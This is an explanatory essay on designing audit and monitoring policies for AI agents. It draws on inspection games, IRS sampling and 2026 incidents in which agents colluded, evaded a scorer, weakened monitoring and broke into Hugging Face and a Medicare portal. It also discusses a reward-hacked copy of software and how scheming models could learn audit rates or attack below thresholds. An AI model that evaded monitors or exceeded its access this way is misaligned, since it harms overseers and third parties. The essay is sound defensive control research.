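Cryptographers settled a similar question in the nineteenth century. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must remain secure even if the enemy obtains it. Only the key, a value that the users can change easily, has to stay secret. The online article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes Claude Shannon's shorter version, "The enemy knows the system."

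The principle is based on experience of how secrets get out. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as causes. All four have counterparts in a company that runs AI agents, where engineers write documents about the monitor, store its settings and may use the agents themselves to maintain its code. The principle requires designers to build a system as though it were public, but not to publish it.

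In threshold monitoring, the audit policy is like the cipher system and the random draw is like the key. A fixed threshold fails Kerckhoffs's test, since publishing it raises the harm in the four-band example from 0 to 2. The randomized threshold passes, because an attacker who learns the policy can do at most 1.60 harm on average. The comparison is imperfect because a good cipher keeps nearly all its strength after publication, while an audit policy that is safe to publish may do noticeably worse than one that relies on secrecy if the attacker never reads the policy.

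#### Audit games with a published policy

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, build the same assumption into a model of auditing. Their main example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patient records without good reason. The hospital can audit only one of several possible violations. It chooses the probability *p* of auditing each and a punishment *x* for anyone it catches. If a violation is worth *u* to the employee when nobody audits it and *w* when somebody does, before any punishment, the employee's average payoff is

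*p*(*w* − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*u*.

The employee knows the probabilities and the punishment, and chooses the violation with the highest payoff. Harsh punishment also harms the hospital whether or not anyone is caught, for example because fear makes staff less productive.

To find the best policy, Blocki and colleagues take each violation in turn, work out the best policy under which that violation is the employee's best response, and then keep the best of the results. Each step is difficult because the punishment is multiplied by the audit probability, so standard methods for linear problems don't apply. Their algorithm gets as close to the optimum as the user wants in a reasonable time.

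The paper gives several reasons for assuming that the employee knows the policy. Employees may learn it by watching what happens to their colleagues, or the hospital may publish it. An employee who knows the policy also has a simple choice to make, so the hospital can predict the outcome more easily. The assumption is also meant to avoid "security through obscurity", which Kerckhoffs warned against.

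*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a less obvious reason to assume that the attacker knows the policy. If the attacker hasn't seen the policy, an analyst has to say how it forms an expectation of it. The usual answer is that the attacker works out what a rational defender would do, which requires it to know the defender's payoffs. An attacker who knows the policy doesn't need to know anything about the defender's aims, so the assumption that sounds more pessimistic requires less knowledge in one respect.

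People adapt to inspections. A field study published by the Cato Institute (2022) examined a ban on selling hake, a kind of fish. Sales fell twice as much in markets with a new enforcement method as in comparison markets. Shoppers working for the researchers found that many vendors had stopped displaying the fish but would still sell it from a hidden supply. Counting the fish on display would therefore have overstated how much enforcement reduced sales.

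### How announcing a policy can help

An operator who assumes that the model knows the policy may gain by announcing it. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with an abstract game whose payoffs fit an auditor who audits too late to undo any harm. The auditor's payoff is 2 higher from honest behaviour than from an attack, and an audit lowers it by 1.

| | Model attacks | Model stays honest |
|---|---|---|
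| Auditor does not audit | auditor 1, model 1 | auditor 3, model 0 |
| Auditor audits | auditor 0, model 0 | auditor 2, model 1 |

If the auditor can't commit to auditing in advance, a rational auditor never audits, because skipping the audit leaves it better off by 1 whatever the model does. The model can predict this, so it attacks, and the auditor's utility is 1.

If the auditor instead commits to auditing half of all actions, the model gets 0.5 on average from either choice. An audit rate slightly above one half makes honesty strictly better for the model, and the auditor's average payoff rises to about 2.5. When audits come too late to prevent harm, deterrence may be the only reason to do them.

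In inspection theory, this is called inspector leadership, an idea that von Stengel traces to a 1966 paper by Maschler. In games where both sides choose at random, the violator has to break the rules sometimes, because otherwise the inspector would stop inspecting. Once the inspector commits to an inspection rate, inspections continue even if the violator always complies, and a tiny increase in the rate is enough to make an indifferent violator comply.

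Korzhyk and colleagues credit von Stengel and Zamir with the general result that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in any equilibrium without commitment, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This holds because the leader could always commit to its equilibrium strategy. Commitment doesn't change the result in zero-sum games such as the four-band example, where the operator loses exactly what the model gains. The worst case there is 1.60 whether or not the operator announces the randomized policy. Commitment becomes valuable if both sides would rather avoid some outcome, such as a caught attack that leads to the model's withdrawal.

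#### False alarms weaken the deterrent

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend the idea to inspectors who sometimes accuse an honest party. The inspector announces a test procedure in advance, as several international safeguards systems do in practice, and the other side then decides whether to comply. Let *d* be the violator's gain if undetected, *b* its loss if caught, *f* the cost of a false accusation and *α* the chance of one. Complying is at least as good as violating if the chance of detection is at least

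(*d* + *fα*)/(*b* + *d*).

With the payoffs from the small game at the start, *d* = 1 and *b* = 4, this gives a required chance of detection of one in five, as before, when there are no false accusations. If the operator withdraws an honest model by mistake 10 percent of the time, with the same loss of 4, the required chance rises to 28 percent, because a model can no longer be sure of avoiding that loss by behaving honestly.

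If a human audit clears an honest action that was flagged, the flag doesn't weaken the deterrent as a false accusation would. A wrong verdict would weaken it, and so would a rule that automatically punishes the model for a high score. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more attacks should therefore have humans audit flagged actions before penalizing the model.

#### When the operator doesn't know whether the model is watching

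Security agencies already use policies designed for an attacker who observes them. Korzhyk and colleagues describe systems that randomize where police set up checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and which flights carry US air marshals. Both systems assume that terrorists watch long enough to learn the probabilities. But an attacker might not watch, in which case a strategy that assumes observation could be the wrong one.

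Korzhyk and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of security games, the defender can use the same optimal strategy whether or not the attacker observes it. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of it, every optimal commitment strategy is also an equilibrium strategy when neither side observes the other's strategy. Audits of single actions meet this condition because each one covers a single target. The proof assumes a calculating attacker who anticipates the defender's strategy, so it doesn't apply to the ignorant model in the first row of the table.

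The result also requires that the attacker strike only one target. When Korzhyk and colleagues let it strike several at once, the commitment strategy was often no longer an equilibrium strategy. A model that runs as thousands of copies could attack in many places at once, so an operator can't rely on the result when planning for coordinated attacks.

### When secrecy deters more

Hidden enforcement can also work better than announced enforcement. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses the example of speeding drivers to ask whether schools should tell pupils exactly what a test will cover. He concludes that incentives should be concentrated on a narrow target for people who find it hard to respond, which means announcing the exact requirements to pupils who learn with difficulty.

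A simple version of the driving problem shows why. Suppose ten police cars each cover one mile of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth 1 per mile to a driver. If the police hide and the fine is 15, the average fine for speeding on any mile is 1.5, so nobody speeds. If they announced their positions, everyone would speed on the other 90 miles. If the fine is only 5, the average falls to 0.5, and drivers speed on the whole road when the police hide. Announcing the positions would then stop speeding on the ten miles they cover.

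The drivers in this example know how many police cars there are and how large the fine is, but not where the cars are. They know the policy but not the random draw, so the argument for hidden police supports a randomized threshold and doesn't conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle. The example also shows that if the penalty is too small to deter attacks across all of an agent's work, it may be better to audit one critical area, such as payments, completely and openly than to try to cover everything.

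Hiding the policy is a separate choice, and its effect depends on what the model would guess. In the small game at the start, the break-even audit rate was one in five. An operator who can audit only one action in ten would invite attacks by announcing that rate, while a model left to guess might suppose the rate was one in four and stay honest. But if the operator audits one action in four and keeps the rate secret, a model that guesses one in ten will attack. Secrecy can therefore help operators whose policy is too weak to deter attacks, but only until the model learns the actual rate.

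Deterrence also has a serious drawback. If announcing the audit rate leads a scheming model to behave well, the model stays in use with a clean record, and the operator never discovers its hidden aim. A model that attacks because it underestimates the audit rate gives the auditors a chance to discover that it is scheming. Whether that chance is worth the risk depends on how much harm one missed attack could do.

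#### The cost of preparing for an attacker who may not exist

A larger objection to assuming a worst-case attacker is that an informed, calculating attacker may not exist. In the four-band example, the fixed threshold is better when careless attacks in band C are more than about a fifth of all attacks. If they are nine tenths, the average harm per attack is 0.2 under the fixed threshold and 1.6 under the randomized one, so preparing for the worst attacker allows eight times as much harm.

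METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives some idea of how plausible the dangerous attacker is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether these companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it robust against strong countermeasures. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

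METR's finding is a judgement about what could happen, not an observation of a model that studied an audit policy and rationed its attacks. The companies could also withdraw from the exercise without public notice, and METR admits to holding back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. But the finding is serious enough that an operator should not set the chance of a calculating attacker to zero.

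The operator can apply one assumption to some actions and the other to the rest. Protecting against an attacker who knows the policy takes few audits in some bands, such as D, but in others, such as C, it requires the operator to leave many suspicious actions unaudited. The operator can use past incidents to find which bands careless attacks usually fall into and keep the audit rate high there. Keeping the draw secret takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to do it.

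### What models appear to know about their monitors

Models can learn a good deal about monitoring from public documents. OpenAI's system cards and guides describe its severity levels, the stages of its review and how quickly people look at serious cases. Later models may well train on this text. They would learn that monitors exist and roughly what those monitors look for, but they couldn't calculate the score of a particular command from a general description. Some agents may also have direct access to parts of the monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two coding agents had weakened the monitoring around their work, so they must have had access to some part of it.

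What a model has read about a monitor can be wrong. The best evidence comes from the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents had read the published paper about the hacking test they were taking, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They worked hard to get round this check, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched it on.

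The agents therefore responded to the oversight they believed was in place, even though it differed from the actual oversight. An operator can't assume that a model will respond correctly to the real audit policy, even if that policy is public. A mistaken belief could make a model more or less cautious than the policy requires. The policy that limits the worst attack works even if the model's belief is wrong, because no choice the model makes can cause more than 1.60 in harm on average if the harm estimates are right and the draw stays secret.

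The incident is weaker evidence about deployed monitors. The agents were reasoning about a scorer that would pass or fail them on a task. In the cases METR saw, their stated reasons for hiding what they had done always concerned the scorer rather than human overseers. Models seem to mention oversight far less in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 seldom wrote about oversight in real conversations, though a model may not write down everything it takes into account.

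#### What copies can learn together

The Hugging Face attack also showed that agents can pool what they know. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some took steps that were likely to make them fail their own task so that the others could learn something about the scorer. An agent with only its own score at stake would have had little reason to do this. METR judges that the group reached several results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

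An audit policy is likely to stay secret for less time if agents pool their observations. An agent that finds out whether auditors examined one of its actions learns almost nothing about the audit rate. If 1,200 agents each shared one such observation about similar actions, they could estimate a rate of 20 percent to within about 2 percentage points. The estimate would take far longer if agents could not communicate, and it would be impossible if they never learned which actions the auditors had examined. An operator can make it harder for agents to communicate and to learn what was examined, but after July 2026 it would be unwise to rely on isolation alone to keep a policy secret.

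If agents learn which actions the monitor flags, pooling their observations could help them predict scores, though it would not reveal a random threshold that the operator has not yet drawn. Whether the threshold is fixed or random, the operator can guard against such predictions by keeping scores and flags out of any files, error messages or feedback that agents can read.

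## Random checks below the threshold, and what follows a catch

Each audit policy so far leaves the lowest-scoring actions unexamined, so a model can attack through such actions for as long as it stays in use. To have some chance of catching these attacks, an operator can use part of the audit budget to check randomly chosen actions below the threshold. Random checks may deter low-scoring attacks, and they also measure how much the monitor misses. They do both much better when attacks are common than when they are rare.

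### Deterring low-scoring attacks

Suppose a model takes 10 million actions and the auditors can examine 1 percent of them, or 100,000. If the operator sets aside a tenth of those audits for random checks, 10,000 audits cover nearly 10 million low-scoring actions, so each action has about a 0.1 percent chance of being audited. By the deterrence formula, this deters an attack only if the model loses at least 999 times as much from being caught as it gains from succeeding. A model that attacks anyway will succeed 999 times on average before the auditors first catch it.

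Spending the whole budget on random checks would cut that average to 99, but the auditors would then be ignoring the monitor's scores altogether.

Random checks do work against an attack that the model repeats very often. If the model quietly copies a few customer records in 10,000 of its 10 million actions, and none of these actions reaches the threshold, random checks of 0.1 percent of all actions will include about ten of the attacks. If it makes only ten attacks, the checks have a 1 percent chance of including any.

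### Measuring what the monitor misses

Alerts show how many attacks the monitor flagged, but not how many it missed. Testing the monitor with planted attacks helps estimate how many it misses, but these tests only measure recall on attacks that somebody has thought of. A random sample of the model's unflagged actions can also include real attacks that nobody thought to test for.

Suppose the auditors find 20 attacks among the alerts and none in 10,000 random checks. By the rule of three, the rate of missed attacks is at most about 3 in 10,000, which allows for 3,000 missed attacks in 10 million actions. The monitor may have flagged every attack, or only 20 out of 3,020, which is 0.7 percent. To show that it flagged at least half, the operator would have to show that it missed no more than 20. That would take about 1.5 million random checks with no attacks found, which is 15 times the entire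 budget.

Finding one missed attack also leaves the total number uncertain. Each random check represents about 1,000 actions, so the best estimate would be 1,000 missed attacks, but the 95 percent range runs from about 25 to about 5,600. The operator would at least know that the monitor can miss attacks, and could study this one to see why it scored so low.

The same 10,000 checks give a fairly good estimate of how often common failures happen. If the agent falsely claims in one action out of 200 that it ran its tests, the sample will contain about 50 cases, and the estimated rate will usually be within 30 percent of the true one.

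### How the US tax authority divides its audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs separate audits to catch tax evasion and to measure it. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes both. Operational audits are meant to collect unpaid tax and go mainly to returns that score high on the Discriminant Function, a formula that predicts which returns will need a large correction. The National Research Program audits a random sample of returns, about 15,000 a year according to the paper. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, which one estimate put at $441 billion.

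An operational audit looks at specific issues, whereas a research audit goes through the return almost line by line. An AI operator should expect random checks to need similar thoroughness, because there is no alert to show the auditor where to look. Even research audits miss some evasion, so the IRS adjusts its estimates upwards for income that auditors find hard to detect.

Operators can also use the random sample to retrain the monitor. The IRS fits its scoring formula to research audits and excludes operational ones. Returns that had already scored high would provide little information about the evaders the formula misses. Likewise, an operator who retrains a monitor only on audited alerts may learn little about the attacks it misses.

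#### The design of the random sample

TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by the Treasury inspectors who oversee the IRS, explains how the agency drew its samples for the 2017 and 2019 tax years. The IRS sorted individual returns into 88 groups, called strata, by income, sources of income and attached forms. For each stratum, it divided the number of returns it wanted to audit by the number it expected to receive. Any return could be selected, but those with high incomes were much more likely to be.

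The table gives three of the strata for 2019. The last column gives the rule-of-three upper bound for a type of evasion that the auditors found in none of the sampled returns.

| Stratum | Returns wanted | Returns expected | Chance of selection | Returns that could still contain the evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance | 1,118 | 72,675,534 | 1 in 65,005 | 195,000 |
| Medium chance | 134 | 590,942 | 1 in 4,410 | 13,200 |
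| Highest chance | 337 | 68,011 | 1 in 202 | 600 |

This is acceptable for the IRS because it wants to know about evasion common enough to affect national revenue. An operator looking for ten attacks in 10 million actions would learn almost nothing from the same design.

A computer selects returns by comparing a random number for each one with the stratum's sampling rate, much as an operator would to randomize a threshold. But the IRS generates 200 million random numbers before the filing season from a seed, a starting value that always reproduces the same sequence, so the draw can be checked later. After a 2022 news report questioned whether the selection had been random, a contractor regenerated the samples from the seeds, and TIGTA confirmed that they matched the originals. An AI operator who wanted similar proof would have to keep the seed where no agent could read it.

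The IRS drew more than 10,900 returns for each of the two years, then cut each sample to 4,000 because it lacked the resources to audit the rest. If the strata kept their proportions, the cut made the sampling error about 65 percent larger. Officials also failed to record the new seeds before drawing the smaller samples, so someone could have tried several seeds and chosen one that kept a particular taxpayer in the sample. TIGTA found no misconduct but continued to investigate how the seeds were chosen.

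Cutting random checks is easy to justify because most find nothing. Henderson and colleagues note that critics object to the burden random audits place on honest taxpayers, and that the IRS was under pressure to shrink its sample further. An operator short of auditors will also be tempted to cut random checks, and won't be able to tell from the alerts whether it is missing more attacks as a result.

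Combining several years of random checks enlarges a small sample. Accounting Today's *IRS to Kick Off Compliance Study* reports the IRS's plan to audit about 13,000 random returns a year from October 2007 and pool the results over rolling three-year periods. If the audits find no violations, pooling three years, or 39,000 returns, lowers the upper limit on the violation rate from about one in 4,300 to one in 13,000. Pooling suits AI models less well than taxpayers, whose habits change slowly. An operator that replaces its model every few months would be averaging over several models that may behave differently.

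### Making every audit count towards the estimate

Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could both collect revenue and measure evasion. Returns audited for their high scores aren't representative of the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this with Horvitz-Thompson estimation, which weights each result by one divided by its chance of selection. An audited return that had a one in 100 chance of selection therefore counts 100 times. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many draws, as long as every return has a known chance of selection above zero.

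Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first audits a fixed number of the returns with the highest predicted corrections. It then groups returns by a transformed version of the prediction, picks a group with probability proportional to the group's average, and picks a return at random within it. If three groups average 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and 1,000 audits remain, the lowest group gets about 100. If that group holds 900,000 returns, each has a one in 9,000 chance of being audited, so any evasion found there counts 9,000 times in the estimate. A setting controls how strongly the audits favour high predictions. Raising it brings in more revenue but makes the estimate less stable.

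The researchers tested this on the IRS's research audits from 2006 to 2014, treating that sample as the whole population. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions brought in plenty of revenue but gave a badly biased estimate of evasion. Making a small share of the audits random removed most of the bias but didn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. Adaptive Bin Sampling did guarantee one and collected comparable revenue, though its estimate varied more from draw to draw. The researchers' objective counts only the money found and the accuracy of the estimate, so it leaves out any evasion the audits deter.

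An operator who randomizes the threshold can already apply this weighting to most bands. In the four-band example, an attack found in band B, C or D counts as about 5.1, 1.5 or 1.1 attacks respectively. A fixed threshold gives no such estimate for actions below it, because those actions are never audited. The randomized policy never audits band A either, but auditing 0.1 percent of that band would use about a tenth of the budget and extend the estimate to all four bands.

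But an unbiased estimate can be useless for rare attacks. If band A contains ten attacks, the auditors will miss all of them 99 percent of the time and estimate zero. In nearly all the remaining cases, they will find one and estimate 1,000. The estimates average ten, the correct number, but no single estimate is close to it.

### When a catch ends the attacks

Counting successes only up to the first catch assumes that a catch ends the attacks immediately. That requires the auditor to recognise the attack, the operator to act before the next one, and the response to reach every copy of the model.

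Suppose the model makes *r* attacks a day, and *D* days pass between the attack that the auditors eventually catch and the moment the operator stops the model. If the monitor doesn't block actions, the caught attack also does its harm. With catch probability *d*, the expected number of harmful attacks is then

(1 − *d*)/*d* + 1 + *rD* = 1/*d* + *rD*.

The table works this out for a model that attacks once a day.

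| Delay | Catch probability 8% | Catch probability 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 days | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| 50 days | 62.5 | 51.3 |

Raising the catch probability from 8 to 80 percent prevents 90 percent of the harm when the operator's response delay is 30 minutes, but only 18 percent when it is 50 days. With the longer delay, the operator would gain far more by responding sooner.

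Delay also makes the attack rate matter. During a 50-day delay, a model that attacks once every 100 days gains half an attack on average, while one that attacks ten times a day gains 500. Slow responses therefore do the most harm when attacks come in bursts. If all the attacks happen before anyone can respond, even a monitor that flags every attack prevents none of them.

If the operator stops only the copy that was caught, the expected number of successful attacks grows in proportion to the number of copies. With an 8 percent chance of catching each attack, 1,000 copies would each succeed 11.5 times on average before their first catch, or 11,500 times in all. Stopping every copy at the first catch reduces the expected total to 11.5, plus the caught attack and any made before the copies are stopped. The operator should therefore treat a confirmed attack as evidence against every copy of the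 model.

### How long the catches took in 2026

The Hugging Face attack shows how each of these steps can fail. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents attacked the platform between 11 and 13 July. An alert from OpenAI's security tool led to the discovery on 19 July, after agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, contacted Hugging Face and connected the two investigations. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

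Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, but the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet the next day.

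In the formula's terms, the monitor flagged the behaviour two weeks before the attack and a person examined it, but the judgement that followed failed. Counting that alert as a catch would therefore overstate how well the system worked. The outside review offers little help in checking these events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

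Stopping every copy took longer still. OpenAI reports that it had shut down all known work with the responsible family of research models by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Stopping a model also doesn't remove what it leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model recovered keys that earlier agents had stored and used them to regain administrator access.

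#### The Medicare portal

The second case took longer to discover. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, says the company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

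OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a public mailbox for security tips. Government staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The government's own systems had not caught the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would look into why.

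The discovery of the Australian breaches depended on an earlier catch. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company found them while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack, and has since extended the review back to November 2025. A random check of 10,000 runs out of a billion would have had a one in 100,000 chance of including the run involved. Once auditors know what an attack looks like, they can search all the logs for it automatically. If the model succeeded 11.5 times before the first catch and the search recognises 80 percent of those attacks, it will uncover about nine. That is too late to prevent them, but the operator learns whom to warn and which kinds of attack the monitor misses.

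Neither case is known to be a deliberately rare attack. OpenAI attributes both to models looking for answers, and its chief strategy officer told the Australian inquiry that the breaches there were accidental and "not super sophisticated". Both took place in internal testing with reduced safeguards. They are evidence of how quickly a leading company noticed and handled misbehaviour that nobody had designed to be hard to find. A rare, disguised attack might well take longer to detect and handle under the same arrangements.

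OpenAI has since changed those arrangements. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If the 27 June alert had counted as severe, this rule would have stopped the flagged run unless somebody had confidently cleared it. The rule will also stop some honest work, so it is practical only for rare alerts.

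### What a model loses when it is caught

The penalty in the deterrence formula is how much a model loses, by its own values, if it is caught. The obvious penalty is withdrawing the model from use, but that is a loss only if the model had something to gain by staying in use.

Suppose each further period in use is worth *v* to a model that behaves, and that the operator would have kept it for another period with probability *k*. Withdrawing it then costs it *vk* + *vk*² + *vk*³ and so on, which adds up to

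*P* = *vk*/(1 − *k*).

If a successful attack is worth the same to the model as one period in use, the break-even audit rate is 1 − *k*, the chance that the operator would have replaced the model anyway. Deterring a model with a 90 percent chance of staying in use takes an audit rate of 10 percent, and deterring one with a 50 percent chance takes 50 percent. A model that expects certain replacement at the end of the period loses nothing by being caught and withdrawn, so only auditing every action would deter it. AI companies often replace their models and announce it, which makes withdrawal a weak threat.

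The calculation also assumes that the model values doing honest work. If it values its deployment only for the attacks it can make later, an audit policy that deterred all of them would leave it with nothing it values in being deployed, so the threat of withdrawal would no longer deter it. That threat can make such a model wait for a better opportunity, but it can't make it give up attacking.

If a model cares what happens after it is gone and expects its successor to share its aim, its own withdrawal matters less to it. But a catch could matter more, because the operator might then train the successor differently. On 25 July, in response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model responsible, and also of the models derived from it. It is unknown whether the prospect of this would have restrained the agents, since nobody varied what they stood to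 lose.

Unlike a threat, retraining changes a model's future behaviour directly, whether or not the model anticipated it. But it can only correct what the operator catches, so it may remove the kinds of attack that auditors recognise and leave the rest. Training can even make missed misbehaviour more common. OpenAI's report describes an agent that was asked to recreate a piece of software, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The grader rewarded the answer, which reinforced the behaviour. Over one of the training runs behind the research model, unauthorised probing of its environment became more frequent.

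Monitoring the model more closely is a milder response than withdrawing it, and suits cases where the auditors can't tell a mistake from a deliberate attack. If the operator raises the catch probability from 8 to 80 percent after a suspicious incident, a model that cares only about future successes loses 98 percent as much as it would from withdrawal, while the operator keeps a useful system. However, the extra audits require either more auditing capacity or fewer audits elsewhere.

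Governments face a similar problem with nuclear smuggling. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight Through Detection and Retaliation* (Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis, 2011) found that inspecting only some shipping containers may not deter an attacker unless the defender can also threaten severe retaliation. The deterrence formula gives the same result. If an attack is worth 99 times the penalty, the defender has to inspect 99 percent of containers to deter it. A government can threaten the people behind a smuggled weapon, but an AI operator doesn't know whether anything it could do to a model would count as retaliation.
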